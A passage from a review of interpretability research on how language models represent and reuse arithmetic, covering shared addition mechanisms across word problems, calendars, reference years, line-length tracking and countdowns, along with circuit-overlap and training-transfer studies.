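They tested the order by copying the last token's whole residual stream from a problem that amounts to 5 + 3 into one that amounts to 11 − 7. At layer 14, the copy should carry the addition but not the 5 and 3. As predicted, it made 18, the answer to 11 + 7, more likely. From layer 15, as the copy began to include the numbers too, 18 became less likely and 8, the answer to 5 + 3, became more likely.

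In a second experiment, they copied activations from a problem that used letters instead of numbers, so its answer was x − y. Copying them into a problem that amounts to 5 + 3 shifted the model's answer from 8 towards 2. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the repairs by Naganna and colleagues, because the first problem had no numbers that could have supplied the 2. The model must have combined the copied subtraction with the 5 and 3 of the second problem. Copying worked about as well between unrelated stories as between closely matched ones, and it also worked for multiplication and division.

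The operation therefore has a similar representation in many different stories, with letters or with numbers. But both problems were always word problems, so the experiment doesn't show that "5 − 3 =" uses this representation too. Copying the whole stream also doesn't identify which components form the representation or respond to it. Two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, followed the same order, but in later layers. In the 7B model, the operation appeared at around layers 18 to 20 and computation began at about layer 22.

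The distinction also helps explain why models fail at word problems. On GSM8K's multi-step school problems, models that didn't write out their steps were better at stating the right expression than at computing its value. Writing out the steps improved computation by 58.7 percentage points on average, but improved expressions with letters by only 6.7. On one-step problems, which are closer to the sums in the other experiments, small models were often better at the arithmetic than at identifying which operation to use.

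### One adder, several routes

These studies mostly examine different stages of the same process. For Llama-3-8B, they fit together as follows:

| Layers | At the last token | Formats in which researchers observed it |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | The operation arrives | Word problems (Cheng and colleagues) |
| 15–16 | The numbers arrive | Direct sums (Mamidanna and colleagues), word problems (Cheng and colleagues) |
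| 18 | MLPs begin to compute the answer | Word problems (Cheng and colleagues) |
| 19 | A linear probe can read the answer | Symbols, word problems and code (Naganna and colleagues) |

The exact layers depend on the method. Earlier probes on plain sums in the same model could already read the answer at layer 16.

Mamidanna and colleagues restricted the early layers and the attention heads but did not restrict the late MLPs. Naganna and colleagues did nearly the opposite. The failure on stories and code is therefore not evidence against a shared adder, because the numbers may never have reached it in a usable form. The two findings would conflict only if format invariance required the whole path from prompt to answer to be the same in every format.

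It is less clear why the numbers fail to reach the last token in the restricted model. Cheng and colleagues found that the numbers reach it at layers 15 and 16 in word problems too, exactly when the restricted model allows this. But they examined only the last token, so they could not tell which tokens the numbers came from. If the numbers came from words to which they had been copied earlier, both results would hold.

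De Varda and colleagues found that three quarters of the top neurons differed between digits and English number words, even though they measured neurons at the last token, after the model has read both numbers. Part of the difference from Naganna and colleagues' results must come from the choice of problems, because one study included the models' many failures and the other identified its neurons only from successes. Replacing numerals with words may also have a larger effect than putting the numerals in a story.

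Low overlap doesn't rule out that the neurons found on digit sums could also compute sums written in words. In models that take images, Nikankin and colleagues could swap the last-token parts of the image and text circuits with little loss of performance, although these parts shared only 38% of their components after a correction for chance. A similar test for number words would keep only the late neurons found on digit sums and count how many sums written in English or Spanish words the model still gets right.

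## Arithmetic and length tracking in ordinary text

Most of the text that language models learn to predict contains no questions about sums or months, but some of it still requires arithmetic. For example, if a journal published its first volume in 1960 and one volume a year after that, a reference to volume 36 should give the year 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. Other text requires tracking length, such as how many characters still fit on a line. A model might use its adder for both tasks, only one, or neither.

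### An addition feature in references and tables

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then drew a graph of how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer.

The graph has separate routes for the size of the answer and for its last digit. On the size route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit route, a "_6 + _9" feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two routes favour 95.

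The intermediate feature is useful because a feature that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold can't recognise a sum in one step. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These two sums contain the same four numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's total input is the same for both pairs. It must then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Gated neurons like those in Llama avoid this limit by multiplying two readings of their input.

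When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. We would expect this answer if both numbers ended in 9 and the size route still supplied the tens digit. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning we would expect 92.

The "_6 + _9" feature also fires in text with no plus sign. It fired in a table of astronomical observations where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. It also fired in a business table where a cost rose by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820. In references to scientific papers, it fires when the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9.

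The researchers report interventions only for the references. For a 1995 paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the graph contained five features also found in plain sums, along with features for when the journal was founded. Suppressing "_6 + _9" changed the predicted year, mainly by weakening later features for the sum. Replacing it with "_9 + _9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

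The change to 1998 is good evidence that the model works out the year's last digit the same way it works out the last digit of a plain sum. If the replacement had only disrupted the prediction, there would be no reason for the year to end in 8. The evidence from the two tables is weaker, because we know only that the feature fires where its sum would be useful. In a table full of numbers, it is easy to find a 6 and a 9 that would explain a 5, whether or not the model added them.

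Even in the references, the shared feature doesn't establish that the model uses the same neurons. Each feature can stand in for the outputs of MLPs in several layers, so it might combine neurons that the model uses in different contexts. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their features can merge steps repeated across layers.

The model also has to avoid giving an intermediate sum as its answer. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. But combined with features that indicate a multiplication, they also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27. If this part of the graph is right, the model can use the same adder for final answers and intermediate steps.

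### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs to know the width, how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word fits. The text doesn't state the width or the character count, and the model receives tokens instead of characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with prose wrapped for the study to widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually breaks lines in the right places.

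In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in an early layer. The averages lie along a twisted curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. Removing these directions had a large effect only where a line break came next. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

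The model computes this count with attention heads in its first two layers. In the first layer, each important head attends only to the last line break for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the head converts to characters at about four per token, with a correction for long and short words. For example, a head that attends only to the line break for four tokens and then covers up to eight would indicate about 16 characters at first, and about 48 once it no longer attends to the line break. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

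Other attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. An attention head forms a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most where the two have the largest dot product. Here, the query encodes the current count, c, and the key at the previous line break encodes the width, w. If both lay on a single circle with period T, and the head rotated the count forward by a fixed offset e, the dot product would be

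cos(2π(w − c − e)/T)

The head's response is largest when exactly e characters remain on the line, where e is the offset. With an offset of 8, the head would respond most strongly at 42 characters on a 50-character line and at 72 on an 80-character line. The actual curve is more complicated than a circle, but circles of several periods describe it nearly as well as the best general-purpose fit.

The model measures the remaining space by combining several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head is not enough. One head, for example, gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. The combined output represents the number of remaining characters as a position on another curve. Changing this position also changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular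 directions, which makes it easy to separate words that fit from words that don't.

### Subtraction without the adder

Finding the remaining space is a subtraction, w − c, and the mathematics resembles the Clock algorithm for addition because both need products of sines and cosines. The Clock algorithm computes these products in MLP neurons, whereas an attention head already multiplies its queries and keys. The boundary heads can therefore compare two lengths without using the neurons that add plain numbers. Line-breaking would then resemble addition without sharing its components.

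The curve for character counts also differs from the circles for plain numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and these ranges widen as the line gets longer. We wouldn't expect this from circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which place 4 and 94 at the same point.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 5 of that model, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.79. Along the two strongest directions, the curve had a period of about 155 characters. The lines were up to 150 characters wide, so the curve made roughly one turn per line. The period may depend on the line width, unlike the periods of the number circles, which are all divisors of 100.

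That comparison covers only two directions, and there could be weaker circles with a period of 10 in other directions. Wrapping the same text at 80 characters would help show whether the period depends on the line width, because it should shrink if it does. T-Tech also used only probes, so its results don't show that Llama uses the curve.

The counting heads seem to serve more than one task. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of them attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example about aluminium diverted the attention of these heads and disrupted the line break, while most of 180 two-character insertions had only moderate effects. Inserting "@@" also distorted the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. The shared disruption is some evidence that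 both tasks depend on the same heads, though "@@" might affect the second task in another way.

### Three heads that count down

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave the model requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When asked for fewer than 11 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the right number. When asked for 24, its median error was less than four words.

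To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers patched activations between requests that differed only in that number. For example, if the model has written five words of a 10-word sentence, patching in the length from a six-word request should make the next word "telescope". They tried this one layer at a time, at the number and at the token after it, "-word". At "-word", the patch began to work at around layer 4, and its effect almost disappeared after layer 18. Most of this information must therefore reach later tokens by layer 18.

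Dunefsky and colleagues then measured how much each attention head in layer 18 brought from "-word" to the words of the sentence. Only heads 24, 28 and 30 brought a noticeable amount. Head 28 is most active early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 peaks at the end. Their combined output grows steadily until just before the target, whatever the sentence's length. The researchers identified these heads by the size of their outputs rather than by removing them. The patching results make it likely that the model needs these heads, but don't measure how much.

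The model can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. In a second experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had seen the shorter strings. The activations at the closing marks therefore carry the length, but the patch replaced all of them and didn't isolate the contribution of the three heads.

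All three heads use the same key vectors, so Dunefsky and colleagues compared these keys across random strings, DNA sequences and requests for sentences of a given length. For each length in one type of prompt, they found the length in another type with the most similar key. The matched lengths followed a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

A straight line can appear even if equal numbers don't match, because the comparison allows for a fixed conversion rate between words and characters. For example, the key for a 10-word sentence might resemble the key for a 40-character string. If the rate isn't one, the keys encode something closer to an amount of text than to the number 10. This would be another difference from the number circles, where 10 falls at the same point whether it stands for an hour or a month.

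The queries encode the current position along a similar curve. In heads 24 and 30, the query and key match best when the position is close to the target length, much as in Claude's boundary heads. Dunefsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is common across models. That is plausible, but whether models share a design is a separate question from whether one model reuses a single mechanism across tasks.

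### Searching text for a known mechanism

Most studies of reuse compare tasks the researchers chose in advance, so they can't reveal a use nobody thought of. Dunefsky and colleagues instead built probes from the output of layer 18's attention. For each one, they took the average output at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence, such as two words, and subtracted the average at all other positions. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations.

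A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised and labelled the passages where a probe responded strongly. The researchers then picked out the ones they found interesting:

| Text | How the model could know the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | Most tweets had a limit of 280 characters |
| SHA-256 hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint | They always have 64 characters |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences in the passage had the same length |
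| Tables drawn with plain characters | Earlier rows set the width of each cell |
| A list of coin tosses | The response stated the number of tosses |

Other examples included haikus and numbers rounded to a given number of digits. The DNA passages gave the researchers the idea for their experiments on repeated strings. The examples are varied, but the researchers chose them by hand and don't say how many of the strong responses were unrelated to a countdown. The probe also reads the output of every attention head in layer 18, so a response could come from heads other than the three that count down.

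A strong response doesn't show that the model uses the countdown either. To test this, researchers could randomly sample passages with strong and weak responses, remove the three heads, and measure whether the model gets worse at predicting where the hash or table cell ends. Removing three other heads from the same layer would serve as a control. Anthropic's search for uses of "_6 + _9" had a similar weakness because it also started from passages where the feature was active, but the researchers followed up one kind of passage with an intervention.

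Work on a related quantity, the number of tokens remaining in a model's answer, gives another reason for caution. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict this number. Probes trained on answers that only counted up or down did not beat a constant guess on ordinary questions in any of 22 combinations of model, training data and test data. Probes trained on ordinary answers beat the constant guess on counting in 10 of 18 cases.

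A probe's failure to transfer between the two settings doesn't show whether the models use the same mechanism in both. The models might track remaining length differently in each. Alternatively, when a model counts down from 50, the number it has just written nearly determines how much is left, so the probe may have learned to read that number instead of a general estimate of remaining length.

### An experiment that could decide

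The countdown is a hard case because it requires the difference between two quantities, but the model may not use its arithmetic mechanisms to find that difference. Dunefsky and colleagues did not test whether the countdown depends on the number circles or on neurons that add. Feucht and colleagues also found their 28 addition neurons in layer 18, but in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so the matching layer numbers are a coincidence.

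A useful first step would be to find which layers of the 70B model perform addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum appears a little over halfway through its 32 layers. The same relative depth in the 80-layer 70B model would be around layer 45. An adder there could not provide input to the heads in layer 18, though it could still process their output. If the model adds before layer 18, the adder could contribute to the countdown from the start.

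The next step would be to find the neurons that the 70B model uses for plain sums and for differences such as "10 − 6 =". Both matter because a countdown might depend on neurons that subtract but don't add. Suppose the model has written six words of a 10-word sentence, so four remain. Researchers could then run three tests:

| Test | If the countdown reuses arithmetic | If it is separate |
|---|---|---|
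| Set the arithmetic neurons to zero while the model writes | The sentence ends in the wrong place | The length stays right |
| Insert the result of "9 − 7 =" in place of the words remaining | The sentence ends after two more words | It doesn't reliably end after two |
| Insert the words remaining into "9 − 7 =" | The model answers 4 | It doesn't reliably answer 4 |

For the first test, the researchers would have to confirm that removing the neurons ruins the model's performance on plain subtraction, and that removing random neurons from the same layers does not. They should also repeat the test with the random strings, where the prompt never states the target as a number. Removing the three countdown heads and testing plain sums would show whether the model also needs those heads for arithmetic.

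The two swaps alone can't settle whether a model reuses its arithmetic mechanisms, because later layers can receive the same representation of a number whether or not the model has calculated it. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared activations from arithmetic prompts with those from a prompt that only asked a model to repeat a number. On one measure of alignment, the repeated numbers matched the arithmetic results slightly better (0.690) than results from different arithmetic tasks matched each other (0.655). On a second measure, the arithmetic tasks matched each other better, by 0.633 to 0.518.

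The swaps therefore need a control in which the 2 comes from "Repeat this number: 2" instead of "9 − 7 =". If swapping in either 2 makes the sentence end after two more words, the countdown and subtraction share a way of representing numbers. If the model still writes a sentence of the right length without its arithmetic neurons, it must use other parts to compute how many words remain.

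## From arithmetic to wider abilities

Llama-3.1-8B relies on one small group of neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. If models build all their abilities this way, from a limited stock of parts that many tasks share, then studying a few simple parts would tell us a lot about how they reason in general. A flaw in one part would also affect many abilities at once. But the step from arithmetic to general ability takes four things for granted:

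1. The parts that do arithmetic also serve other tasks that involve a sum.
2. Wider reasoning either involves such sums too, or is under the same pressure to share parts.
3. Large models have the same organisation as the small open models that researchers can study closely.
4. What happens in a single pass through the network still matters when a model writes out its reasoning or uses a calculator.

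### Tasks that involve a sum

The calendar experiments are good evidence that an adder can serve other tasks, though only in one model. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to reuse addition features for the years in references, but not for the subtraction involved in breaking lines. We therefore can't tell from a task's description whether the model uses its adder.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared Llama-3 8B's circuit for arithmetic problems like "25 + 3 =" with its circuit for completing a range of years, a task Hanna had earlier traced in GPT-2 small. The two circuits did not overlap especially much, although we might expect a model to use some of the same parts to add numbers and to compare them. The arithmetic circuit wasn't particularly similar to that of any other task either.

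### Sums and grammar

Research on the human brain gives some reason to doubt that arithmetic and language share much. Some patients with severe aphasia have lost much of their grammar but can still do calculations with a nested structure. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) applies a similar division to language models, distinguishing formal competence, such as grammar and word meanings, from functional competence, such as reasoning and world knowledge. It argues that models will need separate modules for the two.

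In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano looked for separate language and arithmetic circuits in five models with about two to eight billion parameters. Their ten tasks included three-number calculations in digits or words, three tests of grammar and word meaning, and two parsing tasks. In one parsing task, the model has to name the part of "6 + 2 * 5" that should be calculated first, which is 2 * 5. In the other, it has to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence, such as "students" in "many students study".

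For each task, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit made up of the 2.5% of connections that mattered most, and then tested every circuit on every task. The table gives faithfulness scores for some of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Parsing sums | Parsing sentences | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
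| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Parsing sums | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words are nearly interchangeable, but neither works for grammar. The two parsing circuits also fail on each other's task, though both tasks involve how the parts of an expression group together. If models had a general mechanism for nested structure, we would expect these two tasks to share it.

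The circuit for sums scores 0.36 on parsing sums, but this probably doesn't show reuse of anything specific to arithmetic, because the circuit for subject–verb agreement scores almost as much (0.31). In the other direction, the circuit for parsing sums does no better on the sums themselves than the agreement circuit. This is surprising, because working out "6 + 2 * 5" seems to require knowing which part comes first. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may compute several terms at once or use a collection of heuristics, rather than work through an expression step by step as people do.

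The separation from language is also incomplete. In Qwen3-8B, the three circuits for grammar and word meaning score 0.23 to 0.29 on sums, or 38% to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's own score, while the circuits for sums score close to zero on the three language tasks. Perhaps the language circuits contain some general-purpose connections that sums also need. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the language circuits score only 0.02 to 0.09 on sums.

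A circuit can be fairly faithful on a task even if it shares few connections with the circuit found for that task. The researchers also asked the models to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three" without calculating the answer. The circuit for this task overlapped little with the one for sums, yet its faithfulness on sums was 0.48 in Qwen3-8B, or 80% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. A few connections may account for much of the performance on both tasks. The spelling circuit probably also contained connections it didn't need, because every circuit had the same size. When the researchers kept only as many connections as each task needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, the spelling circuits became worse at other tasks, while the separation between arithmetic and language remained clear.

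The paper lists several limitations. It uses only one method for finding circuits, and its main results concern only the first token of the answer. When complete answers were scored instead, the results for sums in words changed little, and the circuits for grammar and word meaning did worse at parsing sums. The models' accuracy on word problems was only 11% to 37%, so these results are weak evidence about mathematical reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums scored 0.80 on word problems, but the spelling circuit scored 0.78, even though spelling requires no calculation. The shared part could simply be the handling of numbers.

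### From one kind of reasoning to another

Grammar may be a poor test of the argument, since there is little reason to expect a mechanism for addition to help with pronouns. A more important question is whether different kinds of reasoning share components. Hanna and colleagues studied five formal tasks and five functional ones in five models. The functional tasks were naming who receives an object, tracking which object is in which box, recalling an object's colour, completing a range of years and naming capital cities. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance.

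| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The faithfulness scores fit a division between formal and functional tasks better than the overlaps do. But the median score between two functional tasks is only 0.14, so the circuit for one mostly can't do the other. This gives little sign of a common mechanism for reasoning.

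Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". When they left out everything all the circuits shared, each circuit shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide more encouraging evidence for the argument in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks, 20 of which involved formal reasoning: nine in arithmetic, four in logic and seven in code and simple algorithms. The others tested language, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about people. In each of six models, they used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each task.

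The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The researchers then disrupted the neurons for one task during another task by patching in activations from a question with a different answer. Disrupting the neurons for a formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by an average of 32.0 percentage points, but by only 3.0 points on tasks from other domains.

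Some neurons must matter for more than one kind of formal task, because sharing within arithmetic, logic and code separately could not produce an average drop of 32 points. Only about a third of the pairs among the 20 formal tasks are of the same kind. If disrupting the neurons for one kind of task had no effect on the other kinds, the drop within each kind would have to be about 96 points to give that average, which is more than the models' accuracy.

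However, some of the code tasks contain sums. One asks for the output of a program that multiplies a number by 4 and adds 3. An ordinary adder would help with that task, so neurons shared between arithmetic and code don't necessarily indicate a more general mechanism. The logic tasks would be a better test because they don't require calculation, but the averages combine them with the code tasks. Han and colleagues also measured neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where some neurons may help choose an answer rather than work it out.

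One argument is that models face a pressure to keep different abilities apart, because shared neurons could mix up the signals of several kinds of reasoning, and training on one could damage another. This works against the pressure to save parameters. The outcome probably depends on how similar the tasks are, since sharing is more useful when two tasks need the same operation, where it saves parameters and causes little conflict.

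The evidence supports extending the findings about arithmetic to some other formal tasks, at least as a working hypothesis. Disrupting the neurons for formal reasoning had little effect on reasoning about objects or people, so the evidence doesn't support extending the findings to those tasks.

### Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

Researchers can also look for a connection by training a model on mathematics and testing it on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers.

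Whether training on mathematics helps a model's other abilities depends heavily on the training method. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the model's score on a programming benchmark from 29.7% to 40.6% and barely changed its score for following instructions, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems, with written reasoning, lowered the programming score to 21.9% and the instruction-following score to 42.3%.

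It also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
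| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Both models got better at mathematics, but on each of the other four benchmarks, one improved and the other got worse. If mathematics, planning and science simply used the same parts of a model, and training improved those parts, we would expect both models to improve at all three.

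Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any of four subjects improved the mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, but its scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed with training on other subjects. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found no useful transfer between mathematics and programming, since models fine-tuned on either one failed on the other.

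### Transfer without a shared mechanism

When training on mathematics helps with another task, the two tasks may not share a mechanism. The model may just have become better at giving its answers in the expected form. In the study by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the original Qwen model's score on the planning benchmark from 10.7% to 65.4%, a gain of about 55 points. Cheng and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and measured 54.3% before training and 66.1% after, a gain of about 12 points. Since both studies started from the same model, most of the difference between the gains probably comes from how they posed the questions or read the answers.

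Training can also change which strategy a model uses. Cheng and colleagues compared the solutions that Qwen wrote before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy that was absent from the model's original attempts at that question. In one programming problem, all 16 original solutions compared every pair of positions. Better addition wouldn't explain why, after training on mathematics, 11 of the 16 solutions used binary search, which is much faster on long lists.

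One explanation of transfer uses a mathematical model in which choosing a strategy is separate from carrying it out. In this account, training on mathematics makes some strategies more likely, including on other questions that the language model represents in a similar way. This helps if those strategies suit the new questions, but hurts if the training makes the strategies needed for those questions less likely. The same training can therefore have opposite effects on two language models that were initially likely to use different strategies. The explanation fits the results, but it assumes a fixed set of strategies, and the experiments did not test which neurons or attention heads were responsible.

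Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, found something similar within mathematics. They trained five models on small sets of worked solutions and tested them on problems that shared either the topic or the method of solution. For example, a model tested on a probability problem that requires finding a quantity that stays the same might have trained on other probability problems, or on combinatorics problems solved the same way. Training on the same method was better than training on the same topic by 10.8 percentage points on average, and by 14.3 points in a second experiment with other topics and methods.

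This happened even though problems on the same topic had more similar wording. The models must have learned something about the method, but it could be a way of writing solutions rather than a new or improved part that both topics use.

A model trained on questions about one subject sometimes improves at another because of what it learns from its teacher model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a small model learned from a teacher's feedback on its answers to programming or science questions. Its mathematics generally improved, although this training included no mathematics questions. The choice of teacher made more difference than whether the questions were about mathematics, programming or science.

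### A shared mechanism without transfer

Two tasks can also share a mechanism even if training on one doesn't improve the other. For example, many of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on month questions seem to arise after the addition, so more training on plain sums wouldn't correct them.

Training may also improve parts of the model that the tasks don't share. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems written either as code or in ordinary language. After training on code, the model solved 58.5% of the problems in code but only 24.0% of those in ordinary language, compared with 40.5% after training on ordinary language. The model might still use the same parts to calculate in both formats, because training on code could have mainly taught it to read code.

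Transfer from mathematics training to other tasks would be better evidence of a shared mechanism if researchers combined it with ablation. They could find the neurons that a model uses for plain sums, train the model on mathematics, and then test it on planning or programming with those neurons removed. If the trained model lost its advantage over the original, but kept it when researchers instead removed neurons equally important to an unrelated task, the improvement would probably depend on the arithmetic neurons.

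### Larger models

Feucht and colleagues found the shared calendar adder in a model with eight billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues used models with two to eight billion parameters, the largest in which they had enough memory and computing power to trace circuits connection by connection. Scoring individual neurons is more practical than tracing connections in larger models. De Varda and colleagues did this in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues in models with up to 123 billion. These studies identify which neurons matter for a task but do not establish what the neurons compute.

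Large models resemble one another at this coarser level. Han and colleagues studied six models from four families and found that largely the same tasks shared neurons across them. The average rank correlation between models was 0.70, where 1 would mean the same ordering of task pairs. The smallest model had 24 billion parameters, so the broad division between formal reasoning and other domains isn't limited to small models.

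Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the calendar adder, may not be typical even of small models, so it is risky to generalize from it. Kisako and colleagues grouped their ten tasks by how well each task's circuit performed on the others, and compared the groupings between models. The groupings for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B were very similar, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Llama-3.1-8B's grouping correlated much less with that of any of the other four models (0.45 to 0.59). This comparison is not evidence about how the models handle calendars.

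More parameters could also reduce a model's need to share mechanisms between tasks. Results from the small networks of Csordás and colleagues suggest this, and the overlap that Merullo and colleagues found shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. But a larger model can also do more tasks, which need parameters too.

Some large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If such a model sent the last tokens of "6 + 8 =" and a month question to different experts, the two tasks couldn't share neurons in that layer. Whether they shared an adder would then depend on how the model assigns tokens to experts, a factor that doesn't arise in Llama-3.1-8B.

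### Written steps and tools

Most of the evidence about shared arithmetic concerns models that must answer immediately, in a single pass through the network. Models that reason in writing can write out intermediate steps first. If asked which month is six months after August, such a model might write that August is month 8, that 8 + 6 = 14, that 14 − 12 = 2, and that the answer is February.

In this answer, the model writes the calendar question as ordinary sums in digits, so it doesn't need an internal connection between months and its adder. A model with a completely separate mechanism for months could solve the problem the same way. A correct written solution is therefore no evidence of internal reuse, and internal reuse matters less for reaching the answer.

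The mechanism for plain sums may matter more, though, because many tasks now depend on it whenever the model writes a calculation in digits. A mistake in one step may also cause mistakes in later steps. We could test this in Llama-3.1-8B by setting the 28 addition neurons to zero while the model writes its solutions. If the neurons matter for these tasks, the written sums should contain more errors, but the model should still choose the right sums to write.

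*Nothing from Something* (2026) notes, in its discussion of earlier work, that writing out the steps helps a great deal with arithmetic. On school word problems, writing out the steps helped much less with finding the right expression. Small shared mechanisms may therefore explain more about the individual steps of a long solution than about its plan. Cheng and colleagues let their models write up to 16,384 tokens per answer in training, and in answers that long, the choice of strategy can matter more than any single sum.

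A model with a calculator doesn't need to add, but it still has to choose the operation and the right numbers, as it would if it did the addition itself. Getting better at mathematics doesn't guarantee better tool use, since the same training lowered Qwen's score on the tool benchmark and raised Gemma's.

Internal arithmetic still matters when a model cannot write out its working. When it completes the year in a reference or the next figure in a table, the number must directly follow the preceding text, so any addition must happen inside the network.
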